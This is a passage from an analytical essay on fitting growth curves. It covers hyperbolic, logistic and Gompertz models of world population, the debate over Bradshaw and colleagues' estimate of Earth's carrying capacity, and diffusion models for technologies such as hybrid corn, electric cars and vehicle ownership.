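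Yakovenko found that describing world population took at least two equations. On a graph of 1/N against time, hyperbolic growth is a straight line sloping down to zero. World population follows such a line from about 1800 to 2000, and the line would reach zero, meaning an infinite population, in 2030. Before 1700 the slope is only about a quarter as steep. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) uses the same kind of graph for world output and reports a single straight line, with no early era of stagnation, and then a shift to a slower path. Modern values crowd together near zero on these graphs, so a change of slope there is easy to miss.

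If the slope can change once, k is not a constant, even if the feedback is real, and nobody can safely extend the line to a date. Estimated dates for the singularity vary widely. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put it at 2052, give or take ten years, and interpret it as a coming change of regime. Taagepera, using only data from 400 to 1900, gets 1980. As with ceilings, a small change in the assumed shape of the curve can move the date a long way. Johansen and Sornette's exponent is 0.88 if the date is 2030 and 1.14 if it is 2050.

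### Formulas that speed up and then slow down

The simplest way to stop hyperbolic growth is to multiply it by the unfilled share of a ceiling:

dN/dt = kN²(1 − N/K)

The growth rate is then kN(1 − N/K), which rises until the population is half the ceiling and falls after that. World population was about 3.2 billion when its growth rate peaked in 1963, so the ceiling would be about 6.4 billion. The population passed that level in the mid-2000s while still growing by more than 1% a year.

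Taagepera uses a more flexible formula:

N = 3.83 × 10⁹ / [ln(1.28 + e^((1980−t)/22.9))]^0.70

Long before 1980, the exponential term is so large that the 1.28 hardly matters. The logarithm is then almost exactly (1980 − t)/22.9, and the formula is a hyperbola that would reach infinity in 1980. Long after 1980, the exponential term is close to zero, the logarithm approaches ln 1.28, and the population levels off at 10.2 billion. Taagepera calls this a "tamed" hyperbola. From the year 400 to 2010, it stays within 5% of the average of published estimates for most dates, but it misses the population in the year 1200 by 23%.

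For 2023 the formula gives 7.8 billion people growing at 0.9% a year. The recorded figures are 8.06 billion and 0.9%, which is a good match for a curve published in 2014. But the formula fails before 400 CE. For 10,000 BCE it gives 47 million people, while the estimates average under 4 million. Taagepera suggests that an earlier growth cycle levelled off around 1 CE, which would need a separate formula with its own constants.

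Yakovenko borrowed a device from quantum physics known as an avoided crossing. Near the date of infinity, the formula is

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + τ²)

where C is 263 billion and τ is 32 years. Far from 2030 the τ hardly matters, and the curve is a hyperbola. Close to 2030, τ keeps the denominator above zero, so the population peaks at 8.23 billion and then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062. The UN expects about 10 billion people in the 2060s. The formula implies growth of about 0.7% in 2023, when actual growth was 0.9%, and at that actual rate the population would pass 8.23 billion within about two and a half years. An earlier version, Yakovenko (2024), in *The Mathematics of Population Growth*, had put the peak in 2026.

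The two formulas match the past about equally well, yet one levels off and the other falls by almost a third within a few decades. Yakovenko argues that the data rule out levelling off, at least in the version the physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed in 1996. Kapitza's formula puts the largest yearly increase at the date when the hyperbola would reach infinity, which is 2030, but the actual increase peaked long before then. However, that date assumes an exponent of 1, and Taagepera's exponent of 0.70 moves it to 1980, so the objection loses its force.

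Both formulas also get the peak in the growth rate wrong. Population growth peaked at 2.3% in 1963, but Taagepera's curve peaks at 1.6% in 1977–78 and Yakovenko's at about 1.65% in the late 1990s. Taagepera explains the actual peak as catching up after the Second World War. That may be part of it, but then the formula misses the turn from speeding up to slowing down, which it was meant to describe. These errors are hard to see in population totals, which change slowly even when the growth rate changes a lot.

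The extra constants do not explain the turn either. Taagepera says the formula does not show what slows growth. He notes that 22.9 years is close to the time a child takes to grow up, and Yakovenko notes that 2τ, or 64 years, is close to a human lifespan. Both interpretations came after the fit, and almost any number between 15 and 80 would match some stage of life.

In Kremer's longer model, population growth eventually slows because people get richer. Births can exceed deaths only by so much, so once technology improves fast enough, population cannot keep up and income per person starts to rise. Kremer assumes, from studies of fertility, that population growth increases with income among the poor and decreases with it among the rich. Rising income therefore speeds growth up at first and later slows it down, without any shortage of land or food. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive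 Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same combination of feedback and falling fertility to explain why world output accelerated over 10,000 years while income per person in the richest countries grew steadily for the last 150.

Kremer's model has more constants than either formula, and he did not fit the slowdown to data. But it also covers incomes and births, which statisticians record separately from the population total. The model would be doubtful if births had stayed high in countries that grew rich, or had fallen only where food ran short.

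## Whether the slowdown since the 1960s reveals a carrying capacity

In Kremer's model, population growth slows because people have fewer children as they get richer. Bradshaw and colleagues interpret the same slowdown as density feedback, in which the growing number of people itself slows growth, whether through scarcer resources, pollution, crowding or changes in how people live. They describe their population ceilings as the first to come from population figures alone, although Pearl fitted logistic curves to world population between the wars.

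### Three periods and two ceilings

Bradshaw and colleagues regressed the world's yearly growth rate since 1800 on its population, separately for three periods.

| Period | Change in growth rate per extra billion people (95% range) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1949 | +0.33 to +0.46 points | 49% |
| 1950–1961 | −1.0 to +0.5 points | no clear relationship |
| 1962–2023 | −0.25 to −0.23 points | 95% |

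To allow for errors in the estimates, they generated 10,000 random versions of the series, with errors of up to 5% before 1950, 2% in the 1950s and 1% since. The slope stayed positive in the earliest period and negative in the latest. But the slope for 1800–1949 was 0.8 to 1.4 points per billion, nearly three times the original estimate, so the sign of that slope is more reliable than its size.

The 1% errors widen the range for the ceiling from 11.66–12.40 billion people to 11.59–13.36 billion. *Global human population ended self-facilitation in the 1950s* (Bradshaw 2024), an earlier version of the work, gave 11.6–12.3 billion, so small changes in the data have little effect on the ceiling.

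Bradshaw and colleagues expect the population to reach the ceiling between 2067 and 2076, but a population on a logistic curve approaches its ceiling without ever reaching it. With their fitted constants, the population would be 10.5 to 10.9 billion in 2070 and still growing by about 0.3% a year.

They also fitted a Gompertz line and compared it with the Ricker line using Akaike weights, which measure the relative support for each model based on how well it fits the data and how many constants it uses. For the years after 1962, the evidence ratio was about 1,970 to 1 in favour of the Ricker model.

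The difference in fit is small despite the ratio of 1,970. The two lines have the same number of constants, so the ratio depends only on their errors, and small differences multiply over some sixty yearly points. The Gompertz line's squared errors were about 29% larger in total, so it would explain roughly 94% of the variation, compared with 95% for the other line. The ratio also treats each year as independent evidence, although Bradshaw and colleagues found that each growth rate was correlated with those of the two years before.

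Their "sustainable" population of 2.5 billion comes from the earliest period. They took its highest growth rate, 1.1% in 1929–30, and calculated a population of 2.47 billion from it. The actual population in 1930 was only about 2 billion. The rising line does reach 1.1% somewhere between 2.3 and 3.2 billion, a range that includes 2.47 billion.

It is hard to see why that period's fastest growth should mark a population that renewable resources could sustain. The world already ran largely on coal in 1930. The growth rate also reflects medicine and sanitation, which can improve while people use up their resources.

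A second calculation uses the ecological footprint, the area of productive land and sea needed to supply what people consume and absorb their waste. Eight billion people have a footprint of 1.7 Earths. Bradshaw and colleagues set a target of half an Earth. Today's footprint is 3.4 times that target, so the sustainable population at today's average consumption would be 2.35 billion. They also cite an economic estimate of 3.3 billion people living in comfort.

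### Population size and calendar time

The line fitted to the data since 1962 gives growth of about 2.1% at 3.2 billion people, the population in 1963, and about 0.9% at 8.1 billion, the population in 2023. The recorded rate in 1963 was a little higher, at 2.3%. Three different straight lines pass through these two points, depending on the variable on the horizontal axis.

The growth rate fell by 1.2 percentage points as the population grew by 4.9 billion, or 0.245 points per billion people. If the remaining 0.9 points disappear at the same rate per billion, growth would reach zero after another 3.7 billion people, at a ceiling of 11.8 billion.

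If world population follows a Gompertz curve, its growth rate falls linearly with the logarithm of population, N. Since the 1960s, the annual growth rate has fallen by 1.2 percentage points, from 2.1% to 0.9%, while population has risen from 3.2 billion to 8.1 billion, an increase in ln N of ln(8.1/3.2), or 0.93. On the same line, growth would reach zero after ln N rose by another 0.70, which puts the ceiling at 8.1 × e^0.70, or about 16 billion.

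If the growth rate falls by a constant 0.02 percentage points a year from 0.9% in 2023, it reaches zero 45 years later, in 2068. Growth averages 0.45% a year until then, so the population peaks at 8.1 × e^0.2025, or 9.9 billion. The rate then continues below zero, and the population shrinks faster and faster.

The table gives the population in billions, with the growth rate in brackets.

| Year | Line in population | Line in log of population | Line in time |
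|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 9.7 (0.5%) | 9.9 (0.6%) | 9.6 (0.4%) |
| 2068 | 10.5 (0.3%) | 11.0 (0.5%) | 9.9 (0%) |
| 2100 | 11.2 (0.1%) | 12.6 (0.3%) | 9.0 (−0.6%) |
| 2150 | 11.6 (0.03%) | 14.2 (0.2%) | 5.1 (−1.6%) |
| Long run | levels off at 11.8 | levels off at 16 | falls towards zero |

For 2026 the three lines give growth of 0.85%, 0.87% and 0.84%, and Statistics Times, working from UN figures, gives 0.83%. In 2035 the lines would still be only about a tenth of a percentage point apart, at 0.70%, 0.77% and 0.66%. Bradshaw and colleagues compared the lines in population and in its logarithm, but did not report a line in time, the one that ends in decline.

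A regression could hardly have separated the effect of population from that of time, because population rose in nearly a straight line between 1963 and 2023. The world added an average of 82 million people a year, and the yearly figure stayed between about 65 and 95 million. Any quantity that fell steadily over those years therefore also fell steadily as population grew.

A straight line fitted to growth rate against population size can imply a ceiling where none exists. Suppose a population grows from 3.2 to 8.1 billion by adding exactly 82 million people every year, and will go on doing so forever. Its growth rate falls from 2.6% to 1.0% because the same 82 million is a smaller and smaller share of the total. The fitted line explains 94% of the variation and reaches zero at 11.0 billion, a size this population will eventually pass. The real annual increase has fallen since 1990, so real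 growth is slowing more than in this example, but a high R² and a plausible ceiling are not evidence of that, because a constant annual increase can produce both.

The growth rate could also fall by a constant percentage each year, which is the form of the Gompertz curve in which the slowing depends on time. *Effect of decreasing population growth-rate on deforestation and population sustainability* (Aquino and Bologna, 2021) puts this decline at about 1.7% a year since 1960. Starting from 8.1 billion people and 0.9% growth, that decline gives a ceiling of 13.8 billion. The two rounded data points imply a slower decline of 1.4% a year and a ceiling of 15.3 billion.

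Models in which the carrying capacity changes over time can give yet another answer. *Footprints to singularity* (Bystroff and Ustaoglu, 2021) fitted an accelerating curve to population data up to 1970 and attributed the entire shortfall from that curve since then to a falling carrying capacity. In its model, the capacity may already be back at its 1965 level, and the population would peak within ten years or had perhaps peaked already. The population has since grown by about 400 million. A peak by 2031 remains possible in principle, but growth would have to drop from 0.8% to zero in about five years.

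### Births, deaths and the regions

The rival explanation for the slowdown is the demographic transition. Suppose a country has 40 births and 39 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, so it grows by 0.1% a year. Medicine and cleaner water then cut deaths to 15 while births drop only to 36, and growth rises to 2.1%. Later, births fall to 17 and deaths to 8, and growth drops to 0.9%. The world's birth and death rates were close to the second pair in the 1960s and are close to the third today.

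*Human population growth and the demographic transition* describes growth as near zero both before and after the transition. The transition therefore explains with one mechanism why growth sped up after 1800 and slowed after 1963, whereas Bradshaw and colleagues need a rising line and a falling line with a gap between them. The transition does not explain why growth sped up over the ten thousand years before 1800, and it gives no formula for the final population.

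Bradshaw and colleagues repeated their regression for seven regions from 1950. The table gives the approximate time when each region's growth rate began to fall as its population grew, and the population ceiling implied by that decline.

| Region | Slowdown began | Fitted ceiling (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern and south-eastern Asia | around 1960 | 2.3–2.9 |
| Europe and North America | around 1960 | 1.0–1.5 |
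| Latin America and the Caribbean | around 1960 | 0.8 |
| Central and southern Asia | after 1975 | 2.7–3.0 |
| Northern Africa and western Asia | after 1975 | 0.9–1.4 |
| Oceania | after 1975 | 0.02–0.1 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2010 | 3.2–5.2 |

The regional ceilings add up to between 10.9 and 14.9 billion people, and the midpoint of that range is 7% above the midpoint of the global estimate. Bradshaw and colleagues take this as support for the global fit. Half of the width of the regional range comes from sub-Saharan Africa, where the fit is based on about thirteen years of data.

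The order in which the regions slowed fits the demographic transition well. The slowdown reached sub-Saharan Africa about fifty years after it reached Europe, and growth fell faster in richer regions and in those with lower fertility. In several regions fertility began to fall some time before the growth rate did, as expected while deaths were still falling too. Bradshaw and colleagues themselves conclude that the main driver was the intensity of development, powered by fossil fuels.

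China alone showed a stronger relationship between population size and slowing growth than any whole region. Its government also limited most couples to one child for over three decades, partly because its leaders thought there were too many Chinese. One could call the policy a form of density feedback, but that feedback depended on the government's opinion about the right number of people, so the resulting ceiling reflects the policy more than how many people the land could support.

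Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021), in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, used the same kinds of line, in which the growth rate rises or falls with population size, for historic and prehistoric populations. They attributed shifts between these lines to cultural evolution, so using an ecological equation for population growth does not require accepting an ecological limit.

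### Haubrock's comment and the reply

Haubrock raised seven objections in a comment in the same journal, *Environmental Research Letters*. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues replied on 8 July 2026 in *Reply to comment on 'Global human population has surpassed Earth's sustainable carrying capacity'*.

The most important objection is that the demographic transition would produce the same slowdown without any ecological limit. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that the transition describes a pattern and has no fixed cause, and that it need not slow growth, since births and deaths could fall together. They also show that fertility does not simply follow income. Kerala, an Indian state with modest incomes, had about 1.8 children per woman in 1991, which they credit to schooling, public health and the position of women. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were much richer but averaged about 5.8 and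 4.3 children per woman between 1980 and 2000.

These are good arguments against a theory in which income decides everything. They do not support density feedback, because on this account Kerala's parents had small families for reasons that had little to do with population size. Bradshaw and colleagues add that the transition does not predict a nearly linear relationship between growth rate and population over six decades. That is true, but population rose almost linearly over time, so a steady fall in the growth rate from any cause would have produced that relationship. They have not answered this objection.

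Haubrock also thinks it inappropriate to fit a logistic model to a population whose circumstances keep changing. The reply is that such a model only summarises the net relationship between growth and size, whatever the mechanism, and that the original article warned that technology or climate could break the relationship. This supports using the line to summarise the past sixty years, but not to infer a ceiling about 45% above the largest population in the data.

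Another objection is that total world population is a poor measure of crowding. Bradshaw and colleagues answer that many countries, especially in sub-Saharan Africa, lack reliable local counts. They also argue that trade exposes nearly every country to shortages elsewhere, as with food after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and oil after the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz began in February 2026. The lack of local data is a good reason not to compare districts, but they could have compared whole countries. And if trade spreads scarcity so widely, it is harder to explain why growth in Africa began to slow half a century after growth in Europe.

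The original article reported that after 1962 population size accounted for more than 90% of the variation in global temperature. Haubrock points out that any two series with a trend will correlate, even if they are unconnected. Bradshaw and colleagues concede this and call the environmental correlations corroboration rather than proof of a cause. They consider their main regression safer because growth rates usually fluctuate around a steady level instead of trending. But the growth rate fell from over 2% to under 1% between 1962 and 2023, so the main regression also relates one trending series to another, and the same objection should apply to it.

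They also agree that any "sustainable" population involves value judgements. They consider the choice of footprint target unimportant as long as it is below one Earth, because the population is still 3.4, 2.8 or 2.4 times too large at targets of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 Earths. If one accepts the footprint as a measure, humanity is over the limit at any of these targets. But the figure of 2.5 billion depends on the target, since the sustainable population is 2.35 billion at 0.5 Earths, 2.8 billion at 0.6, 3.3 billion at 0.7 and 4.7 billion at exactly one Earth.

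They respond to the complaint that they favour population over institutions and technology by citing publication counts, with 13,869 records for models centred on technology and 1,369 for a method that separates population from affluence and technology. These counts may show that others neglect population, but not whether their own study gives it the right weight. The complaint is minor anyway, since a study of population figures can hardly avoid focusing on population.

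Finally, Haubrock argues that the title overstates the evidence. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that it refers to a sustainable level, not a fixed physical ceiling, which is a fair reading of the article. But their publicity went further. In Flinders University's *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point*, Bradshaw describes the trend as a clear biological signal that humanity lives far beyond what the Earth can support. A fall in the growth rate does not support that statement, though the footprint figures might.

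### Evidence on scarcity and fertility

Scarcity could still partly explain small families. Even if nobody goes hungry, people may have fewer children because they perceive crowding or competition. Expensive housing in dense cities is a plausible example. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a 2002 comparison by Lutz and Qiang, which found a strong relationship between a country's fertility and its population per unit of arable land. Bradshaw and colleagues also cite research linking reproductive health in industrial regions to chemicals from fossil-fuel industries.

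The evidence against scarcity as the main cause seems stronger. Life expectancy rose throughout the slowdown, while child mortality and extreme poverty fell. When an animal population runs short of resources, by contrast, deaths usually rise. The world's ecological footprint first exceeded the Earth's biocapacity in 1970, eight years after the slowdown began, so this overshoot cannot have started it. Canada, with about four people per square kilometre, has slightly lower fertility than the Netherlands, which has more than 500.

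According to *Current Demographics Suggest Future Energy Supplies Will Be Inadequate to Slow Human Population Growth*, greater energy use brings development, which lowers death rates and eventually fertility. An energy shortage could then keep birth rates high for longer, whereas in a logistic model with a carrying capacity, a shortage should stop growth sooner.

Countries with shrinking populations provide a better test, because their size falls as time passes. If size holds growth back, the growth rate should recover as numbers fall. If the cause is something that changes with time, such as schooling or ideas about family size, the growth rate need not recover. Japan's population has been falling since about 2010, and its fertility fell from about 1.4 children per woman that year to about 1.15 in 2024. A recovery might need more time or a larger fall in population, and Japan depends on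 world markets as well as its own land. So far, though, Japan shows no sign of the feedback that a carrying capacity implies.

Bradshaw and colleagues can accommodate all of this because they count schooling, contraception and changing customs as possible pathways for density feedback. Under so broad a definition, almost any cause of low fertility qualifies. The ceiling is then the population size at which growth would stop for any reason, rather than the number of people the environment can sustain.

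### Projections from births, deaths and ages

Demographers usually project population with the cohort-component method rather than by fitting a curve to the total. They start with the number of men and women of each age, apply death rates to find how many survive to the next period, multiply the women of each childbearing age by the birth rate for that age, and add or subtract migrants. Then they repeat the calculation for the next period. The method has no built-in ceiling. The forecaster has to choose future death rates, migration and, above all, fertility.

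A curve fitted to population totals cannot account for the effect of age structure on growth. Take a country with 300 people under 30, 200 between 30 and 59, and 100 aged 60 or over, and suppose that everyone lives to 90 and has children around the age of 30. Even if each generation exactly replaces itself, the total grows from 600 to 800 after thirty years and to 900 after sixty, because the large young generation fills the older age groups. The total then levels off. Demographers call this population momentum.

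Now suppose that each generation has only three quarters as many children as it has members, or about 1.6 children per woman. The total still rises to 725 after thirty years, then falls to 694, 520 and 390 at the next three steps. During the first thirty years the population grows despite fertility well below replacement, and the totals alone don't show that the number of young people is already falling.

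Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026) reports UN figures showing that 131 of 237 countries and areas, home to 68% of the world's people, have fertility below 2.1 children per woman, the approximate replacement level. World population is still growing by nearly 70 million a year.

In late 2026 the UN Population Division still presented its 2024 projections as the current edition. They use 1,910 censuses, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute. The US Census Bureau and IIASA make their own projections, and in July 2026 the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie published a low case in which fertility keeps falling quickly. The table compares the population peaks in all four, including those from the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) and Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand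 as global population could peak* (2026). IIASA's peak is calculated from its published percentages.

| Projection | Peak (billions) | Date of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie, low case | 8.9 | 2053 |
| IIASA, central scenario | about 10.2 | around 2080 |
| UN, 2024 edition | 10.3 | mid-2080s |
| US Census Bureau | 10.6 | 2092 |

The Census Bureau and the UN differ even on the current population, with estimates of 8.2 billion and 8.3 billion for July 2026. Still, age-based projections have a good record over a few decades, because most people who will become parents in the next twenty-five years are already alive. Bradshaw and colleagues note that UN projections for 1970 to 2020 differed from later revisions by only 1 to 2%.

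Over a century, the projections depend much more on assumptions about people not yet born. The United Nations (2024) projects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did ten years earlier, a 6% reduction, partly because birth rates in some countries fell further than expected. Bradshaw and colleagues found that their ceiling agreed best with the UN's high scenario, which assumes half a child more per woman than the central one. For the Ricker line to hold, fertility would therefore have to be well above what the UN expects, but the UN's recent revisions have been downward.

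Of the three lines through the two round points, the one that plots growth against time comes closest to the UN projection, with a peak 0.4 billion lower and more than fifteen years earlier. It also allows the population to fall, but it is still not a good model. Growth would fall by 0.02 percentage points every year indefinitely, so by 2150 the population would be shrinking by 1.6% a year, and there is no reason to expect exactly that.

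### Decline after the peak

A population levels off permanently only if its fertility returns to the replacement level and stays there on average. At any constant fertility below that, each generation is smaller than the last by the same proportion, and the population eventually shrinks exponentially. If replacement is 2.1 children per woman and a generation is thirty years, a population with a fertility of 1.75 eventually shrinks by 0.6% a year and halves every 114 years. At 1.5, it shrinks by 1.1% a year and halves every 62 years.

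Logistic and Gompertz curves level off at a plateau, so they cannot represent a population that peaks and then declines. On the evidence so far, a plateau would be surprising. BioEdge's *What does the world's 'low-fertility' future look like?* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* which projects that more than 97% of countries and territories will have fertility below replacement by 2100.

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso have made the best-known case for lasting population decline. They argue that no known mechanism brings fertility back to replacement once it has fallen below that level, and that low birth rates have persisted under very different governments, religions and economies. *Long-term population projections (2024)*, which they wrote with two colleagues, extends population scenarios beyond 2100. Because earlier projections had not quantified a return from low fertility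 to replacement, it includes scenarios in which fertility recovers and others in which it stays low.

IIASA's central scenario, in which fertility settles at 1.75, leads to the 4.2 billion people in 2300 described earlier. IIASA projects that 23 of its 200 countries, with 28% of the world's people in 2100, will reach their peak population after that year. In its sustainable development scenario, the world's population approaches 1 billion, but KC (2026) stresses in *Humanity after the peak* that this is still not an extinction scenario.

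Estimates this far ahead vary enormously. Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* describes a probabilistic study whose median projection is 11.1 billion people at the end of this century, 10.4 billion a century later and 7.5 billion in 2300. Median fertility in the study also ends up below replacement, so both it and IIASA's central scenario project a decline, but at different speeds.

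Fertility has rebounded before. In the early 1930s, it was below replacement in England, France and Sweden, and forecasters expected populations to shrink, but the baby boom followed. Pearl's curve for the United States failed for the same reason, and anyone who extends today's low fertility for two centuries takes the same risk. However, the boom ended within about two decades, and fertility in most rich countries has now been below replacement for around fifty years.

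Some people would welcome a decline for the sake of the environment. *A world of 4 billion?* (Nater 2026) reports a study that recommends shrinking the population to 4 billion or fewer by 2200. *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* (Kuruc 2026) argues that the gains would be far smaller than people widely believe. Population changes slowly, which supports Kuruc's argument. IIASA's largest and smallest population scenarios differ 16-fold in 2300 but only 1.6-fold in 2100, so choices about family size have little effect on population in the decades when most climate policy has to work. A smaller population might also produce fewer new ideas, which could slow technological progress.

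If fertility returned to replacement, the population would level off, and a later forecaster could fit a curve with a ceiling to it. But the ceiling would depend on when fertility recovered. With the same land, water and technology, a world of 10 billion with fertility of 1.75 would settle at about 5.4 billion if fertility recovered after a century, and at about 4.0 billion if it recovered after a century and a half.

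## How technologies spread through a market

Saturating curves suit product adoption better than population growth. The ceiling on adoption, unlike that on a human population, is often known in advance, such as the number of households in a country, so a forecaster only has to estimate how fast the product will spread and when. People also tend to keep a useful product or replace it with another of the same kind, so adoption tends to level off rather than fall.

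The number of people who could adopt a technology is only an upper bound on the number who will. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the keyboard that August Dvorak designed in 1932 to be easier to use than the QWERTY layout. Almost no typists switched, although all of them could have. Collections of adoption curves mostly cover products that succeeded, which makes the curves look more dependable than they are for forecasting a product that has just gone on sale.

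### Why people adopt

Zvi Griliches brought the logistic curve into economics with a 1957 study of hybrid corn, a seed that raised yields but that farmers had to buy again every year. He fitted a curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in each American state. Iowa went from about 10% to 90% in four years in the late 1930s, while the southern states started about a decade later and moved more slowly. Griliches explained the differences by profit. Seed companies first entered the areas where they could sell the most, and farmers switched faster and in greater numbers where hybrids were more profitable.

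Griliches estimated his ceilings by trying several values and keeping the one that made the data look straightest on logistic graph paper. In some southern states the estimates were well below 100% of corn land. When Robert Dixon returned to the question in 1980, hybrid seed covered nearly all the corn land in most states, and many of the curves were lopsided enough that he preferred the Gompertz. Griliches replied that the ceiling should itself depend on economic conditions that change over time. The ceiling had therefore moved even in the founding example, where the total amount of corn land was known.

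John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric avoided estimating a ceiling by assuming one. In 1971 they treated a new product as a replacement for an older way of meeting the same need, and supposed that it would eventually take the whole market. If f is the new product's share of sales, then

df/dt = bf(1 − f)

In Fisher and Pry's model, a new technology's market share, f, follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The ratio of new to old, f/(1 − f), grows by the same proportion every year, so its logarithm plots as a straight line. Fisher and Pry applied the model to 17 substitutions. Detergents took less than ten years to go from 10% to 90% of the market they shared with soap, while margarine was on course to take more than fifty years to make the same gain against butter.

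Electric cars in China are a current example. Xinhua's *NEVs make up nearly half of China's newly registered automobiles* (2026) puts new energy vehicles, mostly battery cars and plug-in hybrids, at 49.4% of new registrations in the first half of 2026, up from 45.0% a year earlier. The ratio of new energy vehicles to other vehicles among new registrations rose about 20%, from 0.82 to 0.98. If it keeps rising at that pace, the share will reach 90% in about 2038. China Daily's *China's NEV share of new car sales climbs to record 61.6%* (2026) gives a share of 61.6% for September, but for car sales rather than registrations. At the same pace, that share would reach 90% about two years sooner.

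The weak point is the assumption that a new product always replaces the old one completely. Margarine had roughly 70% of the American market in the 1970s, but butter outsold it again by the mid-2000s, a reversal that a curve with a built-in ceiling of 100% cannot represent.

The marketing scholar Frank Bass asked in 1969 what makes an individual buy. In the Bass model, people who have not yet adopted do so at the rate p + qF, where F is the share of eventual adopters who already have. The constant p measures the pull that does not depend on other buyers, such as advertising, and q measures imitation. Multiplying by the share still to adopt gives

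dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

The number of adopters is F times m, where m is the size of the market. If p is 3% a year, q is 40% a year and m is one million people, about 36,000 people buy in the first year. Sales peak after six years at about 116,000 a year, when 46% of the market has bought. After ten years, 84% has bought.

Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, list separate models for mass media and word of mouth. Setting q, the word-of-mouth coefficient, to zero in Bass's equation leaves only the mass-media model, in which sales are highest on the first day and there is no S-shape. Setting p, the mass-media coefficient, to zero instead leaves the logistic curve, which cannot start without a first buyer.

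In the Gompertz curve, the logarithm of the number of adopters covers the same proportion of the remaining distance to its limit every year, so the growth rate depends only on that distance. The table compares the yearly rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so in each model, with p at 3% and q, the logistic r and the Gompertz c all at 40%.

| Share who have adopted | Mass media only | Logistic | Bass | Gompertz |
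|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.4% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 3% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| 50% | 3% | 20% | 23% | 28% |
| 90% | 3% | 36% | 39% | 38% |

On a logistic curve, each new adopter adds the same amount of pull on people who have not yet adopted, while on a Gompertz curve early adopters add far more than later ones, and the first tenth already exert a quarter of the final pull. That might be reasonable if other people watch what the first buyers do, but forecasters have mostly chosen the Gompertz because their data were asymmetric.

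Adoption can follow an S-curve even if buyers do not imitate each other, so a good fit does not prove imitation. Suppose people buy a product as soon as they can afford it, incomes follow a bell curve and the price falls steadily. The few rich buy first, then the large middle group, then the few poor, so total adoption follows an S-curve. The final level then depends on how far the price falls, which cannot be predicted from adoption data.

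Later versions of the Bass model add such influences and differ in how they treat the ceiling. In a 1994 version, a price cut multiplies the rate of adoption but does not change m, so cheaper products reach the same ceiling sooner. In a 1987 version for successive generations of a product, each generation brings in new buyers and also takes over the previous generation's buyers, so the combined market grows. In a third version, which Langrené and colleagues credit to Guarnera and Sebastiani, people can give up the product. If 10% of users drop it each year in the example above and can later come back, adoption levels off at 77% of the market instead of 100%.

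### Car ownership and income

Cars are harder to forecast than telephones, because a family may own none or three. Dargay, Gately and Sommer (2006), in *Vehicle Ownership and Income Growth, Worldwide*, fitted a Gompertz curve with income in the place of time:

V* = γ exp(αe^(βY))

Y is income per person in thousands of 1995 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. V* is the number of vehicles per 1,000 people that a country would eventually own at that income, counting only vehicles with at least four wheels, and γ is the ceiling on V*. The constants α and β are negative. Dargay and colleagues estimated a single α of −5.897 for all countries, while β varies between countries and determines how much income each needs to get near its ceiling. Ownership grows fastest relative to income in countries with incomes between $3,000 and $10,000, where it grows about twice as fast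 as income.

Ownership takes time to reach V* because people have to save up, learn to drive and sometimes move house. In the model, ownership closes 9.5% of the gap each year when incomes are rising. When incomes are falling, it closes 8.4%, because people hold on to the cars they have.

Dargay and colleagues pooled data from 45 countries from 1960 to 2002 because a poor country's own record, like all early data, contains almost no information about its ceiling. They estimated a ceiling of 852 vehicles per 1,000 people for the United States and lower ones for more crowded and urban countries, such as 807 for China, 728 for Germany, 683 for India and 613 for the Netherlands. India had 17 vehicles per 1,000 people at the time, so its estimated ceiling was really the American one lowered for density. This adjustment fails at extreme densities, where the equation would give Singapore a ceiling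 below zero. Dargay and colleagues left out Singapore and Hong Kong because they are far denser than anywhere else.

For China they assumed that income per person would rise from $4,300 in 2002 to $16,000 in 2030. With β at −0.14, V* at that income is about 430 vehicles per 1,000 people. Because ownership lags, they forecast only 269 for 2030.

| | 2002 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| China, vehicles per 1,000 people | 16 | 269 |
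| China, total | 20.5 million | 390 million |
| India, vehicles per 1,000 people | 17 | 110 |
| India, total | 17.4 million | 156 million |
| World, total | 812 million | 2.08 billion |

China had 371 million automobiles at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua, or about 265 per 1,000 people. It registered more than 10 million new ones in the first half of the year, so the total will very probably pass 390 million well before 2030. The forecast was remarkably good, given that it predicted a nearly twentyfold rise over 28 years.

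The forecast's success was partly luck, though, because two errors cancelled out. Income per person in China has grown about fivefold since 2002, while the forecast assumed less than fourfold growth by 2030. But car ownership rose less with income than the equation predicted. With actual income growth, the equation gives roughly 400 vehicles per 1,000 people by now, about 50% more than there are.

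In India only one of the two errors seems large. Carmakers there commonly estimate around 35 cars per 1,000 people. Trucks and buses would add to that, but not nearly enough to reach the 110 vehicles per 1,000 that Dargay and colleagues forecast for 2030, although incomes have grown faster than the 3.5% a year they assumed.

Dargay and colleagues had criticised rival forecasts for setting the ceilings of poor countries too low, and asked what else people there would spend their money on. The question was fair. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, had used a ceiling of about 425 vehicles per 1,000 people for developing countries and expected China to reach 74 by 2025. Dargay and colleagues expected 188, and the actual number was about 260. But in India some of that money has gone on scooters and motorcycles, which make up about three quarters of the country's registered vehicles and which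 their model leaves out. In China, Beijing and Shanghai limit car ownership by rationing licence plates.

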